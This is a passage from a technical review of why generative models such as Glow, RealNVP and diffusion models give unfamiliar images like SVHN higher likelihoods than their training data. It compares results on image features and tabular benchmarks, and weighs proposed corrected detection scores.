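To settle whether Just and Ghosal were right about fully connected flows, researchers would need to compare models that fit CIFAR-10 equally well. Just and Ghosal couldn't do this in 2019 because even their best flow's score was almost 0.9 bits per dimension worse than Glow's. Several newer designs without coupling layers match or beat Glow. *Improving Flow Matching by Aligning Flow Divergence* (2026) reports 2.99 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 for standard flow matching, the method behind rectified flows, and 2.85 for its own variant.

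TARFlow, the transformer-based flow of Zhai and colleagues, would be the most informative model to test. It belongs to the same family as the masked autoregressive flows that Just and Ghosal trained, but it fits photographs better than Glow does. There appears to be no published test of its likelihoods on unfamiliar images.

In a fair experiment, researchers would train TARFlow, Glow, Residual Flow and a large fully connected flow on CIFAR-10, with the same pixel order, scaling and dequantization noise for every dataset. They would save each model at several stages of training and compare AUROCs on SVHN between models with equal bits per dimension. Repeating the test of the normal distribution on the same files would also show which of the two conflicting results is correct.

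A model that uses 3.0 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 ranks the two datasets correctly only if it uses more than 3.0 on the average SVHN image. A Glow trained on SVHN needs only 2.06, so by the entropy decomposition, unfamiliarity would have to add about 2,900 bits per image, nearly three times the 1,020 it adds under Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow. If TARFlow or the fully connected flow reached that figure while Glow and Residual Flow did not, that would support Just and Ghosal's claim that convolutions cause the effect. If all four models gave SVHN the higher likelihood at the same level of fit, the correct rankings of 2019 would more likely reflect poor fit or differences in data preparation.

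## Whether the effect disappears with other kinds of data

Researchers have also trained likelihood models on data other than pixels, mainly features that a pretrained network computes from images and tables of measurements. Inversion is rare on such data, but the reason is hard to identify because most of these experiments change the network and the information in the data as well as removing the pixels.

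### RealNVP on image features

Kirichenko and colleagues passed images through EfficientNet, a convolutional classifier already trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. For each image they kept 1,792 numbers, called an embedding, that the classifier computes before it chooses a label. They then trained RealNVP on the embeddings of one dataset and scored the embeddings of two others. The table compares the AUROCs with those of their RealNVP networks trained on pixels.

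| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Pixels | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.060 | 0.733 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.560 | 0.9999 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.9999 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 0.9999 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.984 | 0.9998 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.990 | 1.000 |

When flows are trained on image embeddings, neither of the two inverted dataset pairs is still inverted. The results for CIFAR-10 and SVHN still depend on which dataset the flow was trained on, though. A flow trained on CIFAR-10 embeddings gives the SVHN image the higher likelihood in about 27% of image pairs, while a flow trained on SVHN embeddings almost never gives the CIFAR-10 image the higher likelihood.

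An embedding has more than half as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that high dimension alone can't explain the failure on pixels. But they also changed the network. Their RealNVP for pixels is convolutional, whereas the version for embeddings has eight coupling layers with fully connected networks and masks that split the embedding in half. The improvement could therefore come from the features, the lack of convolutions, or both.

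### Diffusion models on image features

Later studies replaced RealNVP with diffusion models. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* uses features from ResNet-18, a small convolutional classifier trained on the familiar images and their labels. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar dataset, the likelihood had an AUROC of 0.933 on SVHN and 0.865 on CIFAR-100. Glow and PixelCNN++ can hardly distinguish CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10.

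The good results probably come mostly from the classifier, since a detector that only measures the distance to nearby training examples reached 0.927 and 0.897 with the same features. The diffusion model's likelihood did much worse when the familiar images came from 200 ImageNet classes, with an average AUROC of 0.522 on similar datasets and 0.638 on less similar ones. The distance detector averaged 0.816 and 0.932, and even a normal distribution that treats the features as independent reached 0.709 and 0.772. The paper suggests that the diffusion model was too small or needed longer training.

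Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, compared several pretrained networks and found that the choice of network affected the results more than the choice of detector. With features from a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, the AUROC on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals, was only 0.414. This is below the chance level of 0.5, so inversion can occur even when the likelihoods are computed from features instead of pixels. A network trained to restore missing pixels may keep more information about texture and smoothness than a classifier does, which would explain the difference.

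Ding and colleagues also found that models that fit the density better were better detectors. But in Just and Ghosal's experiments on the pixels of FashionMNIST, detection mostly got worse as the fit improved. Classifier features leave out much of the fine detail that makes some images take fewer bits to encode than others, so a low density for the features of a house number doesn't show that its pixels have a low density.

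### Tables of measurements

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested a fully connected RealNVP on two physics datasets, HEPMASS and MINIBOONE, which have 15 and 50 features after preprocessing. Each dataset contains a signal class and a background class. The researchers trained the model on one class and treated the other as unfamiliar.

| Dataset | Trained on background | Trained on signal |
|---|---|---|
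| HEPMASS | 0.838 | 0.707 |
| MINIBOONE | 0.727 | 0.876 |

The likelihoods of the two classes overlap a good deal, but a model trained on either class does not give the other a higher likelihood on average. By the entropy decomposition, a perfect model of either of two sources gives its own source the higher average log-likelihood if the difference between the sources' entropies is smaller than both KL divergences.

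Two datasets are too few to show that the effect is generally absent from tabular data. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) used all 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, a public benchmark for anomaly detectors. They trained each method on half of the normal rows and tested it on the other half and all the anomalies. Their flow was NICE, the predecessor of RealNVP, and they scored its results by likelihood alone. They compared it with 13 other methods, six older statistical ones and seven based on neural networks. The table shows the flow, its three closest competitors and the method with the lowest mean.

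| Method | Mean AUROC | Average rank | Ranked first or second | Ranked ninth or lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICE likelihood | 0.8575 | 3.74 | 40% of tables | 6% |
| DRL (neural) | 0.8363 | 5.04 | 21% | 9% |
| ICL (neural) | 0.8208 | 5.70 | 30% | 26% |
| LOF (statistical) | 0.8169 | 6.11 | 17% | 26% |
| GOAD (neural) | 0.6086 | 10.60 | 4% | 62% |

More elaborate flows did not help, and the simpler NICE did better than RealNVP on every overall measure. The plain likelihood also did better than the typicality test, which was meant to correct the failure on images.

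Kim and colleagues also ran the flow on ten sets of embeddings, five from images and five from text, and compared it with six of the seven neural methods. The flow did best on nine. On the tenth, a set of IMDb film reviews, its AUROC was 0.501 and the best method reached only 0.540. These tests don't repeat the comparison of CIFAR-10 with SVHN. In the CIFAR-10 set, for instance, the familiar and unfamiliar images both come from CIFAR-10.

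### A definition that depends on the competition

An AUROC of 0.7 may mean that a flow has failed or that the two classes are hard to tell apart. To distinguish these cases, Kim and colleagues define a "counterintuitive" failure by comparison with other detectors. Let A₀ be the flow's AUROC and A₁ to A_k those of k comparison methods. The flow has failed if

(number of methods with Aᵢ > A₀) / k > β
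smallest gap Aᵢ − A₀ among those methods > γ

CIFAR-10 against SVHN meets the criteria for the effect, since Glow's AUROC is about 0.06 while other detectors exceed 0.90. None of the 47 tabular datasets meets them for any β from 8/13 to 12/13 and any γ from 0.3 to 0.6.

The result for one flow on one dataset can change when someone adds or removes a comparison method. The second condition is especially sensitive to this because it uses the smallest gap. For example, if the flow has an AUROC of 0.06, twelve methods have 0.95 and a thirteenth has 0.07, the smallest gap is 0.01, so the result does not count as a failure under the definition, even though every method beats the flow.

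The definition can also miss an inversion that many detectors share. On the yeast dataset, the flow's AUROC was 0.465, so anomalies had the higher likelihood more often than not. Eight of the 13 comparison methods also scored below 0.5, and only seven beat the flow, one of them by 0.0002. Kim and colleagues conclude that yeast is a difficult dataset. But the 2025 study of ResNet-18 features points out that many detectors that don't compute a density still approximate one, for example by measuring distances to training examples. Such methods could agree because they share a weakness.

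To check whether their choices mattered, Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the statistical methods and with only the neural ones, then replaced the smallest gap with the average or the largest. No table qualified in any version. No table could have qualified at γ of 0.3 or more, because no method beat the flow by more than 0.166 on any table. In a stricter check, they kept the original definition and lowered γ, and no table qualified until γ was below 0.001.

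The flow's AUROC was below 0.5 on one of the 47 tables and below 0.6 on five, so inversion is rare in this benchmark. This main finding doesn't need the definition, because the counts don't depend on any other method.

### Whether low dimension explains it

Most ADBench tables have fewer than 100 features, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. For familiar data with independent features, Kim and colleagues study the average likelihood of the familiar data minus that of the unfamiliar data. They prove that if a perfect model would give the unfamiliar data the higher average, the lower limit on this difference falls in proportion to the number of features. With a stronger condition on each feature, the difference itself must be negative.

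Suppose that every familiar feature follows a standard normal distribution, and every unfamiliar one a normal distribution with the same centre but a different variance. The true density then gives these AUROCs:

| Number of features | Unfamiliar variance 0.5 | Unfamiliar variance 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 100 | below 0.001 | above 0.999 |

Adding features strengthens a ranking, whichever direction it runs. Having few features could therefore make an inversion in a tabular dataset mild, but it can't explain why 46 of the 47 datasets have no inversion.

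An experiment on images supports this. Kim and colleagues used independent component analysis to turn the pixel values into components as independent of one another as possible. They kept between 30 and 1,024 components and trained a fully connected RealNVP on them.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | 1,024 components | 512 | 256 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.231 | 0.292 | 0.298 | 0.314 |
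| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.084 | 0.116 | 0.204 | 0.349 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.121 | 0.178 | 0.275 | 0.471 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.852 |

As the theory predicts, the AUROCs move towards 0.5 when fewer components remain, but all three inversions persist at 30 components, about as many as an ordinary table has features. Having many features also doesn't always produce an inversion, since the flow's AUROC is 0.875 on an ADBench table of internet advertisements with 1,555 features.

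High dimension can also cause a different problem, in which flows lose their ability to tell familiar data from unfamiliar data. Kim and colleagues trained NICE and RealNVP on samples from a normal distribution and tested them on a second one with a different mean and the same entropy. A perfect model would, on average, assign higher likelihoods to samples from the training distribution. The flows' AUROC fell towards 0.5 as the number of features rose into the thousands, but only when their networks used a ReLU-like activation function and not a hyperbolic tangent. The problem therefore seems to lie in how these flows estimate the density.

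### Whether weak correlation explains it

Kim and colleagues' second explanation is that neighbouring pixels are more closely related than the columns of a table, such as age and blood pressure. To measure this, they estimated each dataset's intrinsic dimension from the distances between each data point and its two nearest neighbours, then divided it by the number of features. The resulting ratio is low when the features are strongly related. It is between 0.002 and 0.019 for four image datasets, and between 0.389 and 0.810 for four of the tables.

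The contrast is clear, but the link to detection is weaker. The flow ranked below second on 28 tables, and 82% of these have a ratio below 0.5. That percentage means little without the same figure for the other 19 tables. Five of the 28 have a ratio below 0.1, and since yeast is the only inverted table, at most one of those five is inverted.

The embeddings don't fit the explanation well either. Kim and colleagues estimate intrinsic dimensions of 23 and 18 for the CIFAR-10 and SVHN embeddings, which have 512 features each. The ratios of intrinsic dimension to number of features are about 0.045 and 0.035, higher than for pixels but far lower than for those four tables. The flow still had an AUROC of 0.953 on the CIFAR-10 embeddings.

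The results may also depend on which class is treated as familiar. Inversion is expected when the familiar data are more varied than the unfamiliar data, but in many tables the anomalies may be more varied than the normal rows, just as CIFAR-10 is more varied than SVHN. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the entropies of real tables are unknown. Swapping the two classes in each table, as Kirichenko and colleagues did with the physics data, would test whether the choice of familiar class matters.

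### Separating smoothness, convolution and pretraining

The experiment with independent components provides part of the control that the embedding test lacked. It used a fully connected RealNVP without features from a pretrained classifier, and its AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 0.231 with 1,024 components. A fully connected RealNVP with EfficientNet's features reached 0.733, so removing convolutions can't be the main reason for the improvement on embeddings. The comparison is only approximate, because the two flows differ in size and Kim and colleagues don't report how well theirs fitted the images. The 0.231 result also counts against Just and Ghosal's finding that fully connected models separate these two datasets perfectly.

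Decorrelating the pixels doesn't remove the effect of smoothness. In the earlier two-pixel model, the sum of the pixels has a variance of 1.9 and the difference a variance of 0.1. Rescaling them gives two uncorrelated values with a variance of 1 each. After the same rescaling, a smoother pair with the same pixel variance but a correlation of 0.95 has variances of 1.03 and 0.5. Its smoothness now appears as the lower variance of 0.5, so its likelihood is still higher than that of the model's own samples.

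Schirrmeister and colleagues changed the network instead of the data, training a fully connected Glow on FashionMNIST. It mixes all the pixel values with fixed random matrices, so neighbouring pixels have no special role. Its AUROC on MNIST was 0.81, against 0.15 for the convolutional Glow. But it needed 4.8 bits per dimension on FashionMNIST, compared with 2.9 for the convolutional Glow, so the correct ranking may only reflect the poor fit.

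A cleaner experiment would train a convolutional Glow on images whose pixels have all been rearranged in the same random order, then test it on unfamiliar images rearranged the same way. Rearranging the pixels doesn't change the dataset's entropy or any image's true density. It only separates the related neighboring pixels that convolutions rely on. If the images alone cause the inversion, it should remain once the network fits the rearranged photographs well. If it disappears at an equal number of bits per dimension, convolution must contribute to it.

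No experiment of this kind appears to have been published. *From Core to Detail* trained flows on rearranged faces but didn't score unfamiliar images. *Multi-Resolution Continuous Normalizing Flows* trained its networks on ordinary photographs, where they could learn from neighbouring pixels as usual, and rearranged patches only in the test images.

Researchers could measure the effect of pretraining by repeating the embedding test with an EfficientNet with random weights. Its features would come from the same architecture and have the same number of dimensions, but would contain nothing learned from labelled photographs. If SVHN again received the higher likelihood, the improvement in the original test must have come from pretraining.

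Smooth or strongly correlated data other than images would test the role of smoothness more directly. Researchers found high likelihoods for smoothed recordings of brain activity, which suggests that the preference for smooth data isn't limited to images. Kim and colleagues left out raw genomic data, which can have tens of thousands of closely related features. Testing a fully connected flow on such data would show whether strong correlation can produce an inversion without pixels or convolutions.

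## What corrected scores reveal about the cause

Most of the scores that researchers have proposed to replace the plain likelihood are based on an assumption about what causes the inversion. If such a score ranks SVHN's house numbers below CIFAR-10's photographs, this only weakly supports the assumption, because any score that penalises simple images will do the same, whatever causes the inversion. Pairs of datasets in which the unfamiliar images are more complex are a harder test, because the penalty then falls more heavily on the familiar images.

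### Dividing by a background model

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, attribute the failure to image backgrounds. They treat an image as two independent parts, a background, such as the black area around a shirt, and a "semantic" part that is specific to the training data. If the background contributes most of the likelihood, an image with a plain background gets a high score whatever it shows. For a PixelCNN++ trained on FashionMNIST, an image's log-likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with its share of black pixels.

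To cancel the background, they train a second PixelCNN++ on damaged copies of the training images, in which a random value replaces each pixel value with probability μ. The damage should destroy the objects but leave the general statistics intact. The score is

LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

where p₀ is the background model, and a low value means that the image is unfamiliar. The method assumes that both networks predict the background equally well and that the main network has an advantage only on the semantic part of familiar images.

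Suppose the background of a shirt image takes 200 bits under both the main network and the background model, while the shirt itself takes 2,000 bits under the main network and 2,300 under the background model. A handwritten digit takes 300 bits for its background and 900 for its strokes under both models. The digit has the higher likelihood under the main network because it takes 1,200 bits in total, while the shirt image takes 2,200. But the shirt image has the higher log-ratio, at 300 bits compared with 0 for the digit.

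The ratio raised the average AUROC over ten runs from 0.089 to 0.994 for FashionMNIST against MNIST, and from 0.095 to 0.930 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Umapathi and colleagues got slightly lower values when they repeated the method, and suggested this was because their PixelCNN++ was simpler. They also set μ to 0.1 for greyscale images and 0.3 for colour, whereas Ren and colleagues mostly chose 0.3 for FashionMNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10 after tuning.

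The ratio can fail badly with the wrong settings. Ren and colleagues chose μ and the strength of a penalty on large weights by testing each combination on a third dataset. For FashionMNIST they used notMNIST, and in the run they report, six of the nine combinations had an AUROC below 0.5 on it, while the best reached 0.798. They also tuned on FashionMNIST images with 2% of the pixel values changed, which doesn't require a third dataset, and the AUROC on MNIST was still 0.958.

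They also trained an ordinary classifier to separate original images from damaged ones. A perfect classifier for this task would compute the same kind of ratio, yet theirs had an AUROC of only 0.455 on MNIST and 0.508 on SVHN. The PixelCNN++ ratio's success therefore seems to depend on how its two networks generalize to unfamiliar images. This fits the view that networks with the same architecture learn similar low-level predictions, which cancel in a ratio.

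The method also helped on DNA. Ren and colleagues trained a recurrent network on 250-letter stretches of DNA from ten groups of bacteria and tested it on groups that biologists discovered later. The likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C, and it detected the new groups with an AUROC of only 0.626. The likelihood ratio raised this to 0.755. A simple statistic can therefore dominate the likelihood of data other than images, although here the likelihoods of the familiar and new groups overlapped, and the new groups did not generally score higher.

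### Disagreement between networks

If house numbers get high likelihoods because of accidents in training, separately trained networks should disagree about them. Choi and colleagues used this idea in a score called WAIC, after the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion:

WAIC(x) = mean of log p(x) − variance of log p(x)

The mean and variance are taken over several networks with different starting weights. Nalisnick and colleagues had averaged the likelihoods of five Glow networks without removing the inversion, but a plain average doesn't reflect how much the networks disagree. Suppose five networks give a photograph an average of −7,400 nats with a standard deviation of 10, and a house number −5,100 nats with a standard deviation of 60. The house number has the higher average, but subtracting the variances, 100 and 3,600, gives −7,500 for the photograph and −8,700 for the house number,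 so the photograph now correctly ranks higher.

The size of the penalty depends on the unit because variance is a squared quantity. In bits per dimension, the house-number image's standard deviation would be 0.028 and its variance less than 0.001, which is far too small to change the ranking.

WAIC identified house numbers as unfamiliar when it was computed from five Glow networks trained on CIFAR-10. Choi and colleagues had expected it to fail. When they fitted several normal distributions to samples from one source, WAIC was highest at the centre, as the density was, so it shouldn't detect images for being too likely. They found that an image's distance from the centre of the latent distribution varied more between the Glow networks for house numbers and faces than for CIFAR-10 photographs.

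But with PixelCNN++, WAIC was only slightly better than the plain likelihood. Ren and colleagues computed it from five networks and obtained an AUROC of 0.146 on SVHN and 0.221 on MNIST. All five networks produce the inverted ranking, and their scores differ too little for the penalty to reverse it. If estimation error causes the inversion, most of that error must be common to all five networks.

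### Training on outliers

Hendrycks and colleagues changed the network itself, using a method called outlier exposure. They trained PixelCNN++ further with a large collection of other images, and penalised it unless those images had lower likelihoods than the CIFAR-10 photographs by a set margin. This reduced the inversion on SVHN, even though the collection was only a general example of unfamiliar images.

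Like the earlier experiments with RealNVP and Glow, this result shows only that the network can learn a better ranking. After such training, the output reflects both the CIFAR-10 density and, like a classifier's output, the difference between CIFAR-10 and the outliers.

### Combining two tests

Bergamin and colleagues start from Zhang and colleagues' proof that any single score fails on some unfamiliar data. They combine the typicality test with a classical test, Rao's score statistic:

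S = gᵀ I⁻¹ g

Here g is the gradient of the image's log-likelihood with respect to the network's weights, which measures how much further training on the image would change them. The Fisher information matrix I describes how large such gradients usually are. The full matrix is too large to compute for these networks, so Bergamin and colleagues estimate only its diagonal.

The two tests have different weaknesses. In a standard normal model whose only adjustable parameter is its centre, the gradient at a point x is x. A sample exactly at the centre has a gradient of zero, so it passes the score test, but the typicality test rejects it. Two samples at an ordinary distance from the centre pass the typicality test, but if all their coordinates are positive, their gradients add up and the score test rejects the pair.

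Each test gives an image a p-value, the share of held-out familiar images with a more extreme result. Fisher's method combines them into

X² = −2 (ln p₁ + ln p₂)

If the tests are independent, p-values of 0.05 and 0.10 give X² = 10.6 and a combined p-value of about 0.03. The table gives AUROCs for single images.

| Network | Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Typicality | Score statistic | Combined |
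|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.076 | 0.831 | 0.882 | 0.937 |
| Glow | FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.122 | 0.699 | 0.875 | 0.884 |
| PixelCNN++ | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.155 | 0.646 | 0.641 | 0.683 |
| Glow | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.862 | 0.766 | 0.861 |
| PixelCNN++ | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.515 | 0.546 | 0.536 | 0.556 |
| Glow | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.521 | 0.551 | 0.569 | 0.578 |

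Combining the tests usually works a little better than using either alone, but when one test fails, the combination can do worse than the other test by itself. For a Glow trained on FashionMNIST with a different training algorithm, typicality had an AUROC of 0.481, and adding it to the score statistic lowered the AUROC from 0.911 to 0.860. The score statistic's success shows that a network's gradients contain information about familiarity that its likelihood obscures. This supports the view that density is the wrong score, at least for these pairs.

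### Five corrections on ten pairs

The table gives AUROCs for five corrections that Kim and Yoon compared on Residual Flow networks. "Complexity" is Serrà and colleagues' score with PNG as the compressor. "Latent distance" measures how much an image's distance from the centre of the latent space differs from the usual distance, and "typicality" measures how much its log-likelihood differs from the training average. "Ratio" is Ren and colleagues' method, with a second Residual Flow as the background model. "Mixture", from Osada and colleagues, fits three normal distributions to the latent densities and PNG sizes of familiar images.

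| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Complexity | Latent distance | Typicality | Ratio | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.794 | 0.934 | 0.887 | 0.851 | 0.892 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.028 | 0.733 | 0.923 | 0.878 | 0.795 | 0.855 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.016 | 0.800 | 0.941 | 0.949 | 0.446 | 0.933 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.625 | 0.378 | 0.363 | 0.702 | 0.405 |
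| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.881 | 0.207 | 0.770 | 0.972 | 0.849 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.994 | 0.964 | 0.993 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.995 | 0.989 | 0.983 | 0.989 | 0.942 | 0.990 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 0.574 | 0.597 | 0.608 | 0.183 | 0.685 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.979 | 0.341 | 0.006 | 0.969 | 0.087 | 0.992 |

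All five corrections improve results on the three inverted dataset pairs, but each worsens results on at least one pair that the plain likelihood ranked correctly. Latent distance is the most extreme, with an AUROC of 0.934 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.006 for MNIST against FashionMNIST. In more than 99% of image pairs from MNIST and FashionMNIST, the clothing image is closer to the expected latent distance than the digit is, although the plain likelihood separates the two datasets almost perfectly.

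The ratio also fails on MNIST against FashionMNIST. Its AUROC of 0.087 means the main network usually beats the background model by more on clothes than on digits, which contradicts the assumption that the main network's advantage is specific to familiar images. The mixture has the highest average of the five (0.859), but it lowers the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA from 0.635 to 0.405.

The pattern depends partly on the network. Latent distance worked poorly with Glow but much better with Residual Flow, perhaps because Residual Flow's latent density responds more to complexity. So even if a correction works on one dataset pair, that doesn't show what causes the inversion in every model.

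A correction can also improve detection without removing the preference for simple images. Lu and colleagues corrected Glow's likelihood with JPEG file size, using a method inspired by Serrà and colleagues, and ranked the CIFAR-10 test images again. The corrected ranking still correlated at 0.96 with JPEG simplicity and 0.98 with the PixelCNN++ ranking. They conclude that such corrections can move the boundary between datasets without changing the order from simple to complex. This result needs careful interpretation, because the correlation would also be high if file size entered the score with the opposite sign or outweighed the likelihood.

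### Adding noise to unfamiliar images

Kim and Yoon's own method targets the entropy difference between the datasets. Adding noise to house numbers raises their entropy and lowers their likelihood, but a detector doesn't know which images are unfamiliar. The method therefore uses ResNet-152, a classifier already trained on ImageNet, to compare each image's features with those of the training images. If λ is the highest cosine similarity (1 for features that point in the same direction), the method adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation

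σ = 0.4 (1 − λ)

to intensities between 0 and 1, then computes the flow's likelihood.

An image with a similarity of 0.95 gets noise of about 5 intensity levels, and one with a similarity of 0.70 gets about 31. Under any density model, images with the weaker noise need at least 4.4 bits per value on average, and images with the stronger noise at least 7.0. This difference can easily outweigh the 1.075 bits per dimension that separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN under Glow.

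Kim and Yoon also tried replacing the image with pure noise, whose strength again depended on the similarity. They compared both versions with the similarity alone, without any flow:

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Image plus noise | Noise only | Similarity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
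| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The noise-only version works because the strength of the noise encodes the similarity score. The flow gives stronger noise a lower likelihood, and 3,072 independent values are enough to estimate the strength to within about 1.3%. Ranking images by likelihood is therefore almost the same as ranking them by similarity, and measuring the variance of the noise directly would work as well. Removing the image can even help, because a house number's smoothness raises its likelihood and counteracts the drop caused by the added noise.

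Kim and Yoon conclude that entropy, more than an image's meaning, determines how a flow ranks images. The experiment shows that noise strongly affects the likelihood, but the information that separates the datasets comes from ResNet-152. The similarity alone matched or beat the image-plus-noise version on nine of the ten pairs, and Kim and Yoon don't claim that their method outperforms it.

Three tests of whether the flow adds anything used random numbers in place of the similarities. These numbers separated the datasets only moderately, with an AUROC of about 0.76, and adding the flow raised this to between 0.785 and 0.819. But the flows were all trained on SVHN, and their likelihoods alone already have an AUROC of at least 0.995 on the same pairs, so combining them with random numbers made a nearly perfect ranking much worse.

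Another of their experiments suggests that entropy isn't the whole explanation. They tested Glow with pure noise of increasing strength as the unfamiliar data. A network trained on CelebA began to reject the noise at about the same low strength as one trained on SVHN, and at a lower strength than one trained on CIFAR-10, even though Kim and Yoon consider CelebA's entropy comparable to CIFAR-10's. So the extra bits that a network needs for unfamiliar data must matter too.

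### Uncertainty in diffusion models

Some recent detectors use diffusion models but ignore their likelihood. A diffusion model learns to recover a clean image from a noisy copy, so one alternative is to measure its reconstruction error and reject images with a large one. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, prove that this error can be inverted as well. For a perfect model of the familiar images, and a given strength of noise,

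(average error on Q) − (average error on P) = U(Q) − U(P) + M

where P and Q are the familiar and unfamiliar distributions. U is the error of the best possible denoiser for each distribution, and M is the extra error from using the denoiser for P on images from Q. M is never negative, but if the unfamiliar images are much easier to denoise, the total can be. The equation has the same form as the entropy decomposition, with U in place of entropy and M in place of the KL divergence. Replacing likelihood with reconstruction error therefore doesn't remove the advantage of simple images.

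*EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures the model's uncertainty instead. Many clean images could have produced a given noisy one, and a covariance matrix describes how they differ. Its largest eigenvalues are the variances in the directions where the clean images differ most. To estimate them, the program shifts the noisy image slightly in opposite directions and measures how much the denoised image changes. It adds up the largest eigenvalues at each of several noise strengths, standardises each sum using the training images, and adds the results to get the score. A high score means that the image is unfamiliar.

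The argument for EigenScore has a gap. Shoushtari and colleagues show that a denoiser for familiar images does worse on unfamiliar ones than a denoiser made for them, but detection requires comparing two sets of images under one denoiser. Bishop's rule also compares images under one network, so the extra bits that Glow needs for house numbers don't help the rule. The case for EigenScore is therefore mainly experimental. With the same settings, it had an average AUROC of 0.834 over twelve pairs, compared with 0.652 for reconstruction error.

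DUO combines reconstruction error with the sensitivity of features inside the network. Javid and colleagues illustrate the idea with an example in which familiar images lie on two parallel sheets and unfamiliar ones lie halfway between them. Heavy noise hides which sheet an image came from, so the denoiser predicts a point near the middle. It therefore reconstructs the unfamiliar images better than the familiar ones, but the covariance still reflects the uncertainty between the two sheets.

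The later layers of a network can hide this uncertainty, so DUO measures it in one intermediate layer. It shifts the noisy image in 32 random directions and records how that layer's features respond. It chooses the layer by testing which one best separates familiar images from their rotated and flipped copies, so it needs no unfamiliar data. The final score is a weighted sum of the standardised reconstruction error and sensitivity.

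The table gives AUROCs from Javid and colleagues' comparison, including those for a diffusion model's likelihood. The last row is the average over all twelve pairs they tested.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | EigenScore | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.545 | 0.810 | 0.986 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.753 | 0.888 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.635 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.599 | 0.873 | 0.872 |
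| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.558 | 0.880 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.480 | 0.642 | 0.657 |
| CIFAR-100 | CelebA | 0.484 | 0.427 | 0.544 |
| Average of twelve pairs | | 0.584 | 0.838 | 0.897 |

The likelihood in this table isn't inverted on SVHN, but Kamkari and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.064 for their diffusion model. Diffusion likelihoods are often only bounds or estimates, so the two studies may not have measured the same quantity.

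DUO does well when SVHN is the training set or the unfamiliar dataset for a model trained on CIFAR-10 or CelebA. It takes 0.28 seconds per image, compared with 9.48 for EigenScore. Networks trained on CIFAR-100 remain difficult. DUO barely separates CIFAR-100 from CelebA, and EigenScore ranks that pair backwards in Javid and colleagues' test, although the EigenScore paper reports 0.700.
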